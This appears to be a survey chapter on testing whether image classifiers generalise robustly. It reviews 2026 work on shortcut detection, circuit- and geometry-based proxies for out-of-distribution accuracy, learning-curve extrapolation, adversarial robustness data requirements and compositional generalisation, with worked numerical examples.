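Even if an auditor knows where a cue is, its influence may not stay there. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared each image with a version from which they had removed a cue, such as the background. They ran both through the same network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the original image's internal values at the cue's location with those from the edited image. They then calculated

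withdrawability = change in class score from the replacement / change in class score from removing the cue from the image

A withdrawability near 1 means that the replacement removes the cue's effect, and a value near 0 means that the effect remains. In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and architecture, withdrawability eventually fell to a low level and stayed there. This typically began between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, information about the cue had usually spread to other locations. An attribution map calculated at a late layer could therefore show little influence at the grass's location even if the grass had affected the answer.

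Wang and Lu's correction method raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 93.8% for the worst combination of bird and background. On UrbanCars, which has misleading backgrounds and objects, it raised accuracy for the worst group from 47.7% to 77.3%. The method needs a mask marking the misleading cue in every image, so it cannot correct reliance on a cue that nobody has identified.

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under conditions that engineers often face: few images, a strong shortcut, and validation images with the same shortcut. Methods based on explanations generally worked better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which changes an image just enough to change the network's answer, was the most consistent. For example, a network might learn to recognise smiles from a watermark that is usually bolder on pictures of smiling people. If making the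 watermark bolder changes the answer to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the network has used a shortcut. A teacher, either a human expert or a more reliable network, then labels the altered picture correctly and adds it to the training set.

The teacher supplies information that the original images may lack, much as people can label cows on beaches for a network whose training images show cows only in pastures. Most of the other methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. SpRAy can sometimes provide these labels, but it performed poorly when features were complex or when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. Having too few such images in the validation set also made it hard to reliably choose settings for the correction methods.

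### Finding one shortcut and ruling out all of them

By suggesting what to test, an explanation can help show that a network uses a particular shortcut. If a heatmap highlights a copyright tag in horse pictures, engineers can remove the tag from those pictures and add it to others. If the predicted labels change accordingly, the network uses the tag, whether or not the heatmap was reliable.

Certification requires the broader claim that no shortcut for Q is present. A clean-looking set of explanations is weak evidence for this, partly because the pictures examined may not contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender point out that a network can give valid-looking heatmaps for such pictures and still rely on the shortcut on other pictures. If one picture in 1,000 contains it, an examiner who looks at 100 heatmaps has about a 90% chance of seeing none of those pictures. The examiner would need to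 look at about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise the problem.

Heatmaps show which part of an image influenced a prediction, but not necessarily which feature of that part mattered. If a heatmap highlights only the cow, the model may be relying on the cow's overall shape, the texture of its coat or a fine pattern that blurring would erase. Concept tests can distinguish some of these possibilities, but they cover only features that someone has already named.

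An all-clear can establish much less than a warning. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a cow classifier relies on a shortcut, and that the shortcut is equally likely to be visible or invisible. An examination detects 90% of visible shortcuts and 10% of invisible ones, and gives a false alarm for 20% of clean networks. A warning raises the chance of a shortcut to 71% and gives the engineer a suspected feature to change as a further test, while an all-clear lowers the chance only to 38% and gives the engineer no feature to test.

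A better examination would lower that figure, but engineers would need to know how often it misses the kinds of shortcut that real networks learn. Experiments with planted tags and stripes measure the miss rate only for tags and stripes. Engineers could instead try to account for everything that affects the network's answers. This is one aim of research on circuits, the internal connections that compute a prediction.

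## Internal measurements that forecast failure

Engineers may be able to predict where a network will fail without fully understanding its circuits. Doctors used cholesterol levels to predict heart disease well before biologists had mapped how the body handles fats. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for networks. Researchers calculate an internal measure for many networks and check whether it tracks accuracy under changed conditions. If it does, engineers can use it to predict failures in a network they have not tested under those conditions.

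An internal measurement is a proxy for robust generalisation. Ordinary test accuracy is also a proxy and is easy to measure, so an internal measurement is worth computing only if it predicts robust generalisation better than test accuracy does.

### The cloud of features for each class

By its final step, a classifier has turned each photograph into a list of numbers called features. If we treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, photographs of cows form one cloud and photographs of camels another. The final step separates the clouds with flat boundaries.

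Chou and colleagues measure the shape of these clouds using only images from the training source. Effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of independent directions in which a cloud varies, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating it from other clouds. Utility, Ψ, runs from 0 to 1. It is low when the network has compressed a cloud more than necessary, and it approaches 0 as the cloud collapses to a single point.

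Both appear in a formula for how easily flat boundaries can separate the clouds. Suppose we keep only N randomly chosen directions of the space. The smallest N that leaves the clouds separable at least half the time is

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes, and R is the spread within each cloud relative to its centre. With two classes, a dimension of 10, a utility of 0.9 and an R of 1, N is about 11. Halving the dimension halves N, so a low dimension makes the training classes easier to tell apart. Chou and colleagues found that a low dimension also tends to go with worse results on other classes. They suggest the network has specialised too far and relies on a few features that suit only its training classes.

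They discovered the pattern in small networks. They trained five architectures on CIFAR-10, varying the optimiser, random seed and other settings, and every network reached between 88% and 95% accuracy on ordinary test images. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise the 100 new classes in CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted the new classifier's performance only weakly and inconsistently. Effective dimension and utility predicted it strongly across all five architectures, at other network sizes, and when the new classes came from ImageNet. The participation ratio, a simpler measure of dimension, also predicted it well.

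### A test on published networks

The software library PyTorch offers two sets of trained weights for many architectures, an older set and a newer one that is more accurate on ImageNet. For 20 such pairs, Chou and colleagues predicted that the weights with higher dimension and utility would do better on nine other datasets, such as flowers, cars and aircraft. As before, they trained a new linear classifier for each dataset. The table gives five of the pairs.

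| Architecture | Dimension, older and newer weights | ImageNet accuracy, older and newer | Correct predictions out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet Y (1.6GF) | 11.06, 8.60 | 77.95%, 80.88% | 8 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48, 9.14 | 78.31%, 82.28% | 7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 9.19, 10.59 | 78.47%, 81.60% | 8 |
| Vision transformer (L/16) | 9.56, 6.49 | 85.15%, 88.06% | 4 |
| Vision transformer (H/14) | 9.89, 8.32 | 85.71%, 88.55% | 1 |

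The two measures agreed on a winner for 14 of the pairs listed in the results. This gives 126 predictions, of which 92 (73%) were correct. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of these cases.

The measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 pairs. Always picking the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right 85 times (67%). The other seven correct predictions all come from one architecture, WideResNet-50. The test is therefore good evidence that newer training recipes often produce features that transfer less well, but weak evidence that geometric measures can identify the exceptions.

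The choice of weights also matters less if engineers can retrain the whole network for the new task. When Chou and colleagues did this, the older and newer weights performed about equally well.

### New classes or new conditions

In these tests, which Chou and colleagues call out-of-distribution, the classes change. A cow classifier would do well if its features were useful for telling tulips from roses, given labelled examples of both. To generalise robustly, however, the same classifier has to recognise a cow on a beach with no further training.

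They tested one change of conditions with the classes held fixed, using CIFAR-10 images corrupted by blur, noise and other distortions. The geometric pattern did not hold there. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not a fully reliable one, which fits the linear relationship Miller and colleagues found between ordinary test accuracy and accuracy on images with artificial fog.

There is also no dimension above which a network is safe. Untrained networks have very high dimension and generalise poorly, so dimension is useful only for comparing trained networks with similar ordinary accuracy. A high dimension does not show which features a network uses. A cow classifier that relied on the background could still have a high dimension if its features varied with the kind of pasture, the season and the light.

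### Deep and shallow connections

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses the circuits inside a vision transformer. It gives each internal connection a weight by estimating how much the model's output would change if that connection carried its average value instead of its actual one. The calculation needs images but no labels.

Their first score, Dependency Depth Bias, is meant for choosing a model before release. It compares connections from late (deep) layers with connections from early (shallow) ones:

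Dependency Depth Bias = log(total weight of deep connections / total weight of shallow connections)

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so even an early layer can affect the output directly. The version of the score with the best overall results counts only these direct connections to the output. It is the natural logarithm of the deep layers' total weight divided by the shallow layers' total weight. If the totals are 0.60 and 0.02, the score is 3.4. If they are 0.30 and 0.10, it is 1.1. A higher score should mean better generalisation, because early layers mostly respond to simple patterns such as colour, while later layers can combine these into whole objects. Later layers can also combine them into backgrounds such as meadows, so a deep feature may still be a shortcut.

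Peng and colleagues tested the score on PACS, on photographs from camera traps and on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. For each dataset, they trained many vision transformers from six starting points, including CLIP and random weights. The table gives the share of the variation in performance on new sources that each measure accounted for (R²), averaged from the results for individual tasks in the supplement to *Inside-Out*.

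| Dataset | Tasks | Ordinary accuracy | Average thresholded confidence | Dependency Depth Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 12 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Camera traps | 12 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Camelyon17 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Dependency Depth Bias was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy on 23 of the 26 tasks. One exception was the move from paintings to photographs, where ordinary accuracy was already an excellent predictor (0.976, compared with 0.957 for Dependency Depth Bias).

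Two features of the experiment probably inflate the score. First, the networks varied widely in quality. On PACS, those that started from random weights averaged 48% on familiar images, and those with the best pretraining averaged 97%. Sorting such a mixture is easier than choosing between two networks that both score 97%, which is the choice underspecification makes hard. Second, Peng and colleagues found the contrast between deep and shallow connections by searching for patterns in the same tasks they used for evaluation, and they compared several cut-offs between "deep" and "shallow" on those tasks. The cut-off made little difference to the version in the table, but for another version the best cut-off gave an R² of 0.75 and the others gave 0.43 to 0.49.

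The deepest features aren't necessarily the most robust. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) describes training a linear classifier on each layer of a vision transformer, using datasets increasingly unlike the pretraining data. The greater the difference, the worse the final layers did compared with the intermediate ones. This can be consistent with the earlier evidence in favour of depth, because this experiment tested which layers are useful for a new task, while the earlier evidence concerns which layers an existing classifier depends on.

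### Watching a released model

Peng and colleagues' other score, Circuit Shift Score, is for a model already in use. They calculate the model's circuit on both familiar images and unlabelled images from the new conditions, then measure how much the two circuits differ. One version ranks each circuit's connections by weight and correlates the two rankings. With four connections, identical rankings give a correlation of 1, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and a complete reversal gives −1. The lower the correlation, the more the accuracy should have fallen.

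The *Inside-Out* abstract reports that Dependency Depth Bias and Circuit Shift Score improved on earlier proxies' correlation with performance by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%. The version on the conference website gives 11.0% and 45.3%, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Circuit Shift Score was tested on satellite images, tissue slides, PACS and altered ImageNet pictures, using one network for each dataset. The nine "new" sets of PACS images were made by randomly splitting each of three styles into three parts, so they provide much less evidence than nine separate shifts would.

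Peng and colleagues turn the score into an alarm by calibrating it on images artificially altered with effects such as fog, blur and cartoon filters. Suppose the lowest acceptable accuracy is 90%, and a certain thickness of fog brings the network down to that level. The score on those foggy images becomes the alarm level. This helps engineers judge whether a model is still good enough better than a ranking does, but it assumes that accuracy and circuits change together on real shifts as they do in fog. That may be false for a classifier that relies on background colour. It could use much the same connections on a beach as in a field, so its circuit would barely change while its answers became wrong.

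Circuits are also noisy to measure. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found in a vision transformer can differ between runs with different random seeds, even when the images come from the same distribution. The circuits become more consistent when more images are used. An engineer would need to know how much the score varies on familiar images before interpreting a change. Finding the circuit was also slow, taking about 13 times as long as an ordinary run of the network on the same images.

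*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related measure, which compares how much each internal channel contributes to predictions on test images and on training images. Its correlation with the gap between training and test performance was usually above 0.8. But the measure requires labels, because it compares each test image with the average pattern for its true class. Engineers who have labels can count the errors directly, so the measure is useful for diagnosing failures rather than forecasting them.

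### The Circuit Alignment Score

In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) aim to predict robustness without images from the new conditions. They propose that a good network should recognise cows with the same circuit in every domain (source or style of image), and camels with a different one.

They extract a circuit for each class in each domain, then compare circuits with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and depends on their nodes and connections. Take two domains, photographs and sketches, with these invented similarities:

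| | Cow circuit in sketches | Camel circuit in sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Cow circuit in photographs | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Camel circuit in photographs | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The Circuit Alignment Score is the average similarity for the same class minus the average similarity for different classes:

(0.8 + 0.6)/2 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The score can fall in two ways. If the network used different circuits for sketched cows and photographed cows, the same-class average might drop from 0.7 to 0.3, which would lower the score to 0.1. If it began to process cows and camels alike, the different-class average might rise from 0.2 to 0.6, again lowering the score to 0.1. Engineers can use the full table to see which of these happened and to which classes.

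The main experiment used 48 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three ways of limiting overfitting. Banerjee and colleagues trained them on three of the four PACS styles, calculated the score from those three, and measured accuracy on the fourth. The rank correlation between score and accuracy, averaged over the four choices of test style, was 0.88.

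The next table compares this with other measures on PACS and two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet. The last three rows use only vision transformers, so they are not directly comparable with the first three.

| Measure | Images needed from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary accuracy | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
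| Average thresholded confidence | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Circuit Alignment Score (transformers) | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Dependency Depth Bias (transformers) | Unlabelled | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score (transformers) | Unlabelled | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

This pool also mixes strong and weak networks, from simple fully connected ones to vision transformers. Differences between architectures do not fully explain the score's correlations, which were still 0.91 to 0.95 when Banerjee and colleagues compared networks of a single architecture.

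### Whether the score really needs no target data

Calculating the score requires images from several domains, but none from the domain where engineers will use the network. The theory behind the score requires those several domains to be a random sample from the same population of domains as the new one.

Banerjee and colleagues define a network's true robustness as its average accuracy over this population, and its true score as the average alignment over the same population. In practice, they can only average over M sampled domains. Let m be the true difference between two networks' scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. The chance that the sample puts the two networks in the wrong order is at most

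σ² / (M × m²)

If m and σ are both 0.1, the limit is 1% with 100 domains but 33% with three, the number PACS provides. The experiments show the same dependence on the number of domains. With a single source domain, the correlation with accuracy on PACS and the other collections was only about 0.39 to 0.52, because there was nothing to compare the circuits with.

If an engineer's cow photographs all come from pastures on three farms, they are sampled from a population that excludes beaches. A network that recognises cows by the grass can use the same grass circuit for all three farms and a different circuit for camels in the desert. Its alignment score would then be high, but it would fail to recognise cows on a beach.

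The formula also covers only the step from sampled scores to true scores. To link true scores to accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one network is more accurate than another over the population, its true score is also higher. They prove that a network with perfect accuracy everywhere must have consistent, distinct circuits, but the reverse does not follow, as the grass circuit illustrates. For ordinary networks, they support the assumption with the experiments and acknowledge that they have not proved it. A correlation of 0.88 is good support for the general tendency, but the measured scores still rank some pairs of networks in the wrong order.

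Any score calculated from a network and its source images alone, including Chou and colleagues' geometric measures, needs an assumption of this sort. The proof about unseen beaches shows that the same source images, and therefore the same network, circuits and score, are compatible with very different accuracies on beaches.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal guarantee of a circuit's stability, but not of the network's accuracy. For example, the certified parts of the crocodile circuit would still have been in it if somebody had used a slightly different set of crocodile pictures to find it.

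The method adapts randomised smoothing, but deletes images where the original adds noise to pixels.

1. Take the pictures of one class and delete each with a probability of 0.6.
2. Find the circuit using the pictures that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with different deletions.
4. Keep a component if the evidence shows that it would appear in more than 95% of such circuits. Leave out any component whose status is uncertain.

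The number of changes the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − 0.95) / log(0.6), rounded down

This gives 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one picture would not change the decision about a certified component. Other settings allow more changes, up to 59 if the sets of pictures are large enough.

Anani and colleagues also report that their certified circuits scored 94% on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, while a full ResNet-101 scored 7%. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, with the rest of the network switched off, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%. To get 94% in practice, an engineer would have to know what was in each picture before choosing the circuit.

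The certified circuits seem to leave out some incidental features. For digital watches, the stable units responded to watch faces, while many of the unstable ones responded to hands and wrists. Leaving out an incidental feature works when it appears in only some of the pictures. If grass appears behind 99.95% of the cows, units that detect grass will be in the circuit whichever pictures are deleted, and the method could certify them.

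Stable circuits would still be useful to the other proposals, because a forecast based on a circuit is more trustworthy if the circuit does not depend on the particular images used.

### Ranking models and certifying one

Almost all the evidence for these scores consists of correlations, which measure how well a score ranks networks. Suppose three cow classifiers have accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% on beach pictures and scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The rank correlation is perfect, so an engineer can use the scores to pick the best classifier, but that classifier is still wrong on two beach pictures in five. A score of 0.5 is even less informative to an engineer with only one classifier, who has no other scores to compare it with.

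To certify a single network, engineers would need a cut-off score and evidence that networks above it nearly always keep their error within the limit across the whole family Q. By the rule for counting failures, if 60 independently trained networks scored above the cut-off and all were robust, engineers could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of such networks would fail. Banerjee and colleagues' whole pool had 48 networks. Engineers would also have to measure the robust error of all 60 on labelled images from across Q, and the result would apply only to networks made in a similar way.

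A score can also stop working when the kind of shift changes. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that an older group of proxies, which predict a network's trained accuracy from its untrained design, became markedly less effective when used to predict out-of-distribution accuracy. The table shows how far the 2026 proposals have been tested for this, and by whom.

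| Proposal | Result for a single network | Tests on other kinds of shift | Independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, geometry | None, only comparisons | Nine datasets of new classes; the pattern failed on corrupted images | None known |
| Peng and colleagues, Dependency Depth Bias | None, only comparisons | Office-Home and DomainNet, by a rival group | One, partial |
| Peng and colleagues, Circuit Shift Score | An alarm, calibrated on artificial changes | Office-Home and DomainNet, by a rival group | One, partial |
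| Banerjee and colleagues, Circuit Alignment Score | None, only comparisons | Three collections, all with changes of style | None known |
| Anani and colleagues, Certified Circuits | A guarantee about the circuit, not the accuracy | Four collections of shifted images, for circuits only | None known |

Banerjee and colleagues, a rival group, made the comparison that comes closest to replicating Peng and colleagues' work. Their correlation for Dependency Depth Bias on PACS (0.89) is almost identical to the average of Peng and colleagues' own results, so it may not come from a new experiment. The score had not been tested before on the other two collections, and its correlation fell to 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.63 on DomainNet. It was still informative there, but less so than on the tasks used to develop it. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) also builds on the idea, but it uses a different circuit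 measurement to predict errors by language models, so it does not test the original scores.

Even an imperfect ranking can reduce the labelling needed to choose a network. With cartoons as the new domain, the best of Banerjee and colleagues' 48 networks was among the five with the highest alignment scores. Engineers would have had to test the top seven networks to find it if they had ranked them by ordinary accuracy, and the top 18 if they had used average thresholded confidence. Even with alignment scores, they would need labelled cartoons to learn which of the five was best and whether it was good enough to use.

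## Estimating how much data is enough

Engineers can use internal scores only after they have trained a network, but they have to decide how many images to collect before then. This number is the n in the definition of sufficient data. Researchers have tried to calculate it in advance, either by extrapolating from smaller training sets or by proving how many images a task requires.

### Extrapolating a learning curve

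A learning curve plots a network's error against the number of training images, n. It often lies close to

error(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

The constant c is the error that remains no matter how many images engineers add from the same source. The rest of the error shrinks as n grows, at a rate that depends on b.

Suppose engineers train a cow classifier on 400, 1,600 and 6,400 pictures and measure errors of 7%, 4.5% and 3.25%. The first quadrupling reduced the error by 2.5 percentage points and the second by 1.25. If each further quadrupling reduces it by half as much as the one before, the remaining reductions add up to 1.25 points, so c is 2%. These figures also give b = 0.5 and a = 1, so the error with n pictures is 0.02 + 1/√n. To reach an error of 2.5%, the engineers need 1/√n to equal 0.005, which takes 40,000 pictures. An error of 2.1% would take a million pictures, and no number of pictures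 would bring it down to 1.9%.

The estimate is very sensitive to the measurements. If the third error had been 3.35% instead of 3.25%, the fitted c would be 2.37%, and reaching 2.5% would take about 237,000 images. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.1 points, since an error of 3.25% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.18 points.

Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem in real vision tasks. They fitted four kinds of curve to results from up to 600,000 ImageNet images and extrapolated to 900,000, where the true accuracy was 67%. The predicted accuracies were wrong by only 1 to 6 points. But their estimates of how many images were needed to reach 67% were wrong by 120,000 to 310,000, because accuracy rises so slowly there that a small error in predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated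 number of images.

They then simulated engineers who start with a tenth of ImageNet, estimate how many more images they need, collect them, and repeat. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, and the data collected as a share of the minimum needed. Each share is the lowest across a range of accuracy targets, so a figure below 100% means the engineers missed at least one target.

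| Curve | Error in predicted accuracy | One round | Five rounds | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (the formula above) | 23.9 points | 43% | 85% | 107% |
| Logarithmic | 17.2 points | 47% | 90% | 106% |
| Algebraic root | 60.1 points | 33% | 94% | 103% |
| Arctangent | 3.2 points | 102% | 103% | 108% |

The arctangent curve predicted accuracy best and never fell short, but it could be very wasteful. For the 67% target, it led engineers to collect about 4.5 million images in the first round, five times what they needed. The correction in the last column makes engineers aim above their target accuracy, by a margin that Mahmood and colleagues set using CIFAR-10. With this correction and five rounds of collection, engineers using the three optimistic curves usually collected between 1 and 2.5 times the minimum. With only one round, the correction could make them collect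 far too much. In a task that involved mapping a car's surroundings, it raised the power law's lowest share from 58% of the minimum to more than 24 times the minimum.

Researchers have since improved the curves. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (2023) reports that a two-piece power law usually estimates how much data is needed better than a single power law does. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula for extrapolating vision performance when the number of images, training steps and weights change together.

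### The distribution behind the curve

Even a better curve predicts error only on the kind of images that engineers used to fit it. Mahmood and colleagues assume that the source of the images stays the same. In the cow example, the estimate of 40,000 pictures therefore applies only to err_P, the error on the training distribution.

If only 0.05% of the cow pictures show no grass, a network could use grass to identify cows, memorise the few exceptions and reach the forecast error of 2.5%. If the engineers had also plotted its error on pictures of cows on beaches, that curve would have stayed at 100%.

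This second curve is worth plotting if engineers can get enough labelled beach pictures for a test. If the error on beaches falls steadily as the training set grows, they can extrapolate the curve in the same way. If the error levels off too high, they know they need different images. If accuracy on the line holds for this shift, they can also convert the forecast for pastures into one for beaches.

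Error in new conditions can also fall more slowly than ordinary error as training data grows. *Into the danger zone* (2026) studies networks that learn mathematical functions and tests them on inputs from a different distribution. Its theory permits large shifts if the functions are regular enough. In the experiments, error on shifted inputs fell as a power of the number of examples, but more slowly than ordinary error. An image label can change abruptly between two similar photographs, so it is unclear how far this result applies to classifiers.

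Two theories explain why learning curves often follow a power law, and both trace it to the data. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat a task as a long list of separate patterns, from common to rare. The frequency of the kth pattern is proportional to k^(−α), and a network learns a pattern once it appears in the training set. If a pattern makes up a share p of the source, the chance that n images all miss it is (1 − p)^n. Adding up the patterns that are still missing gives

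avoidable error ∝ n^(−(α − 1)/α)

When α is 2, the exponent is −1/2, as in the cow example, and halving the avoidable error takes four times as many images. When α is 1.5, rare patterns make up more of the source, and halving the error takes eight times as many. A pattern that never occurs in the source stays missing however large n is.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the same relationship from a model of how people and machines gain experience. Novikov also shows that three different mechanisms produce power-law curves of the same shape, and concludes that we cannot work out a learner's internal structure from its learning curve. So we cannot tell from a smoothly falling curve whether a classifier is getting better at recognising cows or grass.

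An important limitation of both theories is that they assume a network learns each pattern separately. A classifier that recognises cows by their shape may also recognise a cow on a beach, even if it has never encountered a beach, and neither theory accounts for this. Novikov acknowledges that the model does not represent generalisation or the transfer of skills.

### Robustness to small changes

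Even if Q contains only slightly altered versions of familiar images, a network may need far more training data to handle them than it needs for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of artificial data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

Each "picture" is a list of d numbers. The two classes have opposite centres, so wherever the centre for cows has +1, the centre for camels has −1. To make a picture, we take the centre of its class and add random noise to every entry. The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). It can hide the signal in any single entry, but the class is easy to identify from all d entries together.

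One labelled picture is enough to learn this task. The classifier uses that picture as a template. It multiplies each entry of a new picture by the matching entry of the template, adds up the products, and gives the new picture the template's label if the total is positive. With high probability, this classifier's error is at most 1%.

If an adversary can change every entry by up to η, the number of pictures needed for robustness is about η²√d.

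1. The signal contributes about d to the total, because it adds about 1 in each of d positions.
2. If the template is the average of n labelled pictures, the noise in each of its entries is about σ/√n.
3. The adversary pushes every entry against the template. When noise dominates the template, this lowers the total by about η × d × σ/√n.
4. To keep the loss below d, √n has to exceed η × σ. Since σ is about d^(1/4), n has to exceed about η²√d.

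A better learning algorithm would not remove this need for data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than about η²√d / log d pictures, any learning algorithm will be wrong on about half of the altered pictures. With so little data, the adversary can use a small shift to cancel everything that can be learned about the centres from the pictures, which makes the two classes look alike. The proof needs only one fixed shift for each class, so it also applies to a distribution shift of that kind without an adversary who reacts to the classifier.

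The number of extra images needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model of the data, every entry in a picture is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each altered entry to the nearer of the two values undoes the adversary's changes, so one picture is again enough. The researchers tried similar rounding on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white. It greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness, but it made no significant difference on the colour pictures in CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

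We cannot use the formula to calculate how many photographs a real network needs, because photographs are not noisy copies of two centres and the proof does not give usable constants. But the experiments support its main prediction. In 2018, a CIFAR-10 network classified nearly all its altered training images correctly but only 47% of altered test images, as we would expect if the training set was too small for robustness.

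In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested how far more data and computing would improve robustness. They found that the best accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images had risen from 44% to 71% in six years, and that extra computing improves robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% by training a network on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set contains. The alterations changed each pixel value by at most 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. They also fitted a learning curve with a term for the size of the network:

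loss = E + A/W^s + B/n^t

W is the number of weights and n is the number of images. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited, and s and t control how fast the other two terms shrink. Both E and B depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones, so if the generated images are unrealistic, some loss will remain however many are used.

With perfect images in unlimited supply, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small study that people also get about 90% of these altered images right. People don't score higher because some alterations change the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Reaching the human level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. This is a long extrapolation from current methods, and a better training method could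 change the estimate. Still, it shows that a dataset large enough for close to 100% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be far too small for robustness to changes that people barely notice.

### Variety and volume

The family Q usually includes larger changes than these, such as familiar animals in unfamiliar places. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more images or more varied images help a network with new combinations of familiar things.

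Each picture in the experiment has two labelled properties, such as shape and colour, with the same number of possible values for each. Ten shapes and ten colours, for example, make 100 combinations. During training, the network sees every shape and every colour, but only some of the combinations. The test uses the rest. A classifier faces the same problem if it has seen cows on grass and camels on sand and must now label a cow on sand.

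The researchers first trained ResNet-50s with three values for each property, pairing each value with two of its three possible partners. The networks were almost always right on familiar combinations, but on new ones their accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by 78 points. Some properties transferred much better than others, and in every dataset accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3 to 17 points.

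Next, they kept the combinations fixed and added images. Each value now appeared with only one partner. For example, every circle might be red and every square blue. Quadrupling the training set, from 7,500 to 30,000 images in two of the datasets, still left drops of 60 to 80 points on new combinations. We would expect this from the proof about unseen beaches, since colour and shape predict the labels equally well in such data, and more images of the same combinations cannot separate the two.

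Adding combinations helped much more. The table shows how networks changed as they saw a larger share of the possible combinations. The second column comes from a linear classifier trained on the network's features using every combination, to test whether the features contain the information at all.

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy when the linear classifier sees every combination | Accuracy on new combinations |
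|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% |
| More than 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, the network's features contain enough information to identify both properties, but the network still often gets new combinations wrong. Uselis and colleagues link the improvement above 75% to a change in how the features combine. They became close to additive, which means that the features for a picture are the sum of one part for each property. If the cow classifier's features were additive, then

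features(cow on sand) = features(cow on grass) + features(camel on sand) − features(camel on grass)

The network could therefore classify a cow on sand correctly without having seen one. The researchers prove that if features are perfectly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent of one another, two combinations for each value are enough to learn a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly. With ten animals and ten backgrounds, that means 20 of the 100 combinations.

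However, the networks in these experiments became strongly additive only after training on more than 75% of the combinations, which left few to predict. Pretraining might provide additive features without requiring so many combinations. The researchers tested this on published networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, by learning the parts from two combinations for each value. In every dataset, the best network recognised at least one property in new combinations more than 90% of the time, but none came close to the perfect results that fully additive features would give. CLIP did best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes.

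These experiments used simple or computer-generated pictures and varied only two labelled properties at a time. The researchers also used the test images to choose the best version of each network, which favoured the networks. Real photographs have many more properties. Ten animals, ten backgrounds and ten kinds of weather make 1,000 combinations, and even LAION's 400 million web images lack most combinations of common nouns and adjectives, such as "melted apple". The 75% figure is therefore not a suitable target for real datasets. The comparison between volume and variety is more useful, and it is consistent with the dispute over CLIP, where the kind of training images mattered more than their number.

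If engineers can collect only a limited number of images, they have to choose which conditions to cover. Novikov solves a simple version of this problem. Suppose that 50% of the pictures a deployed classifier receives show pastures, 30% farmyards, 15% roads and 5% beaches, and that the classifier learns a setting from one training picture of it. The table gives the expected share of these pictures that show settings the classifier has learned.

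| Training pictures | Same proportions as in use | Equal proportions | Best proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.5% | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| 20 | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

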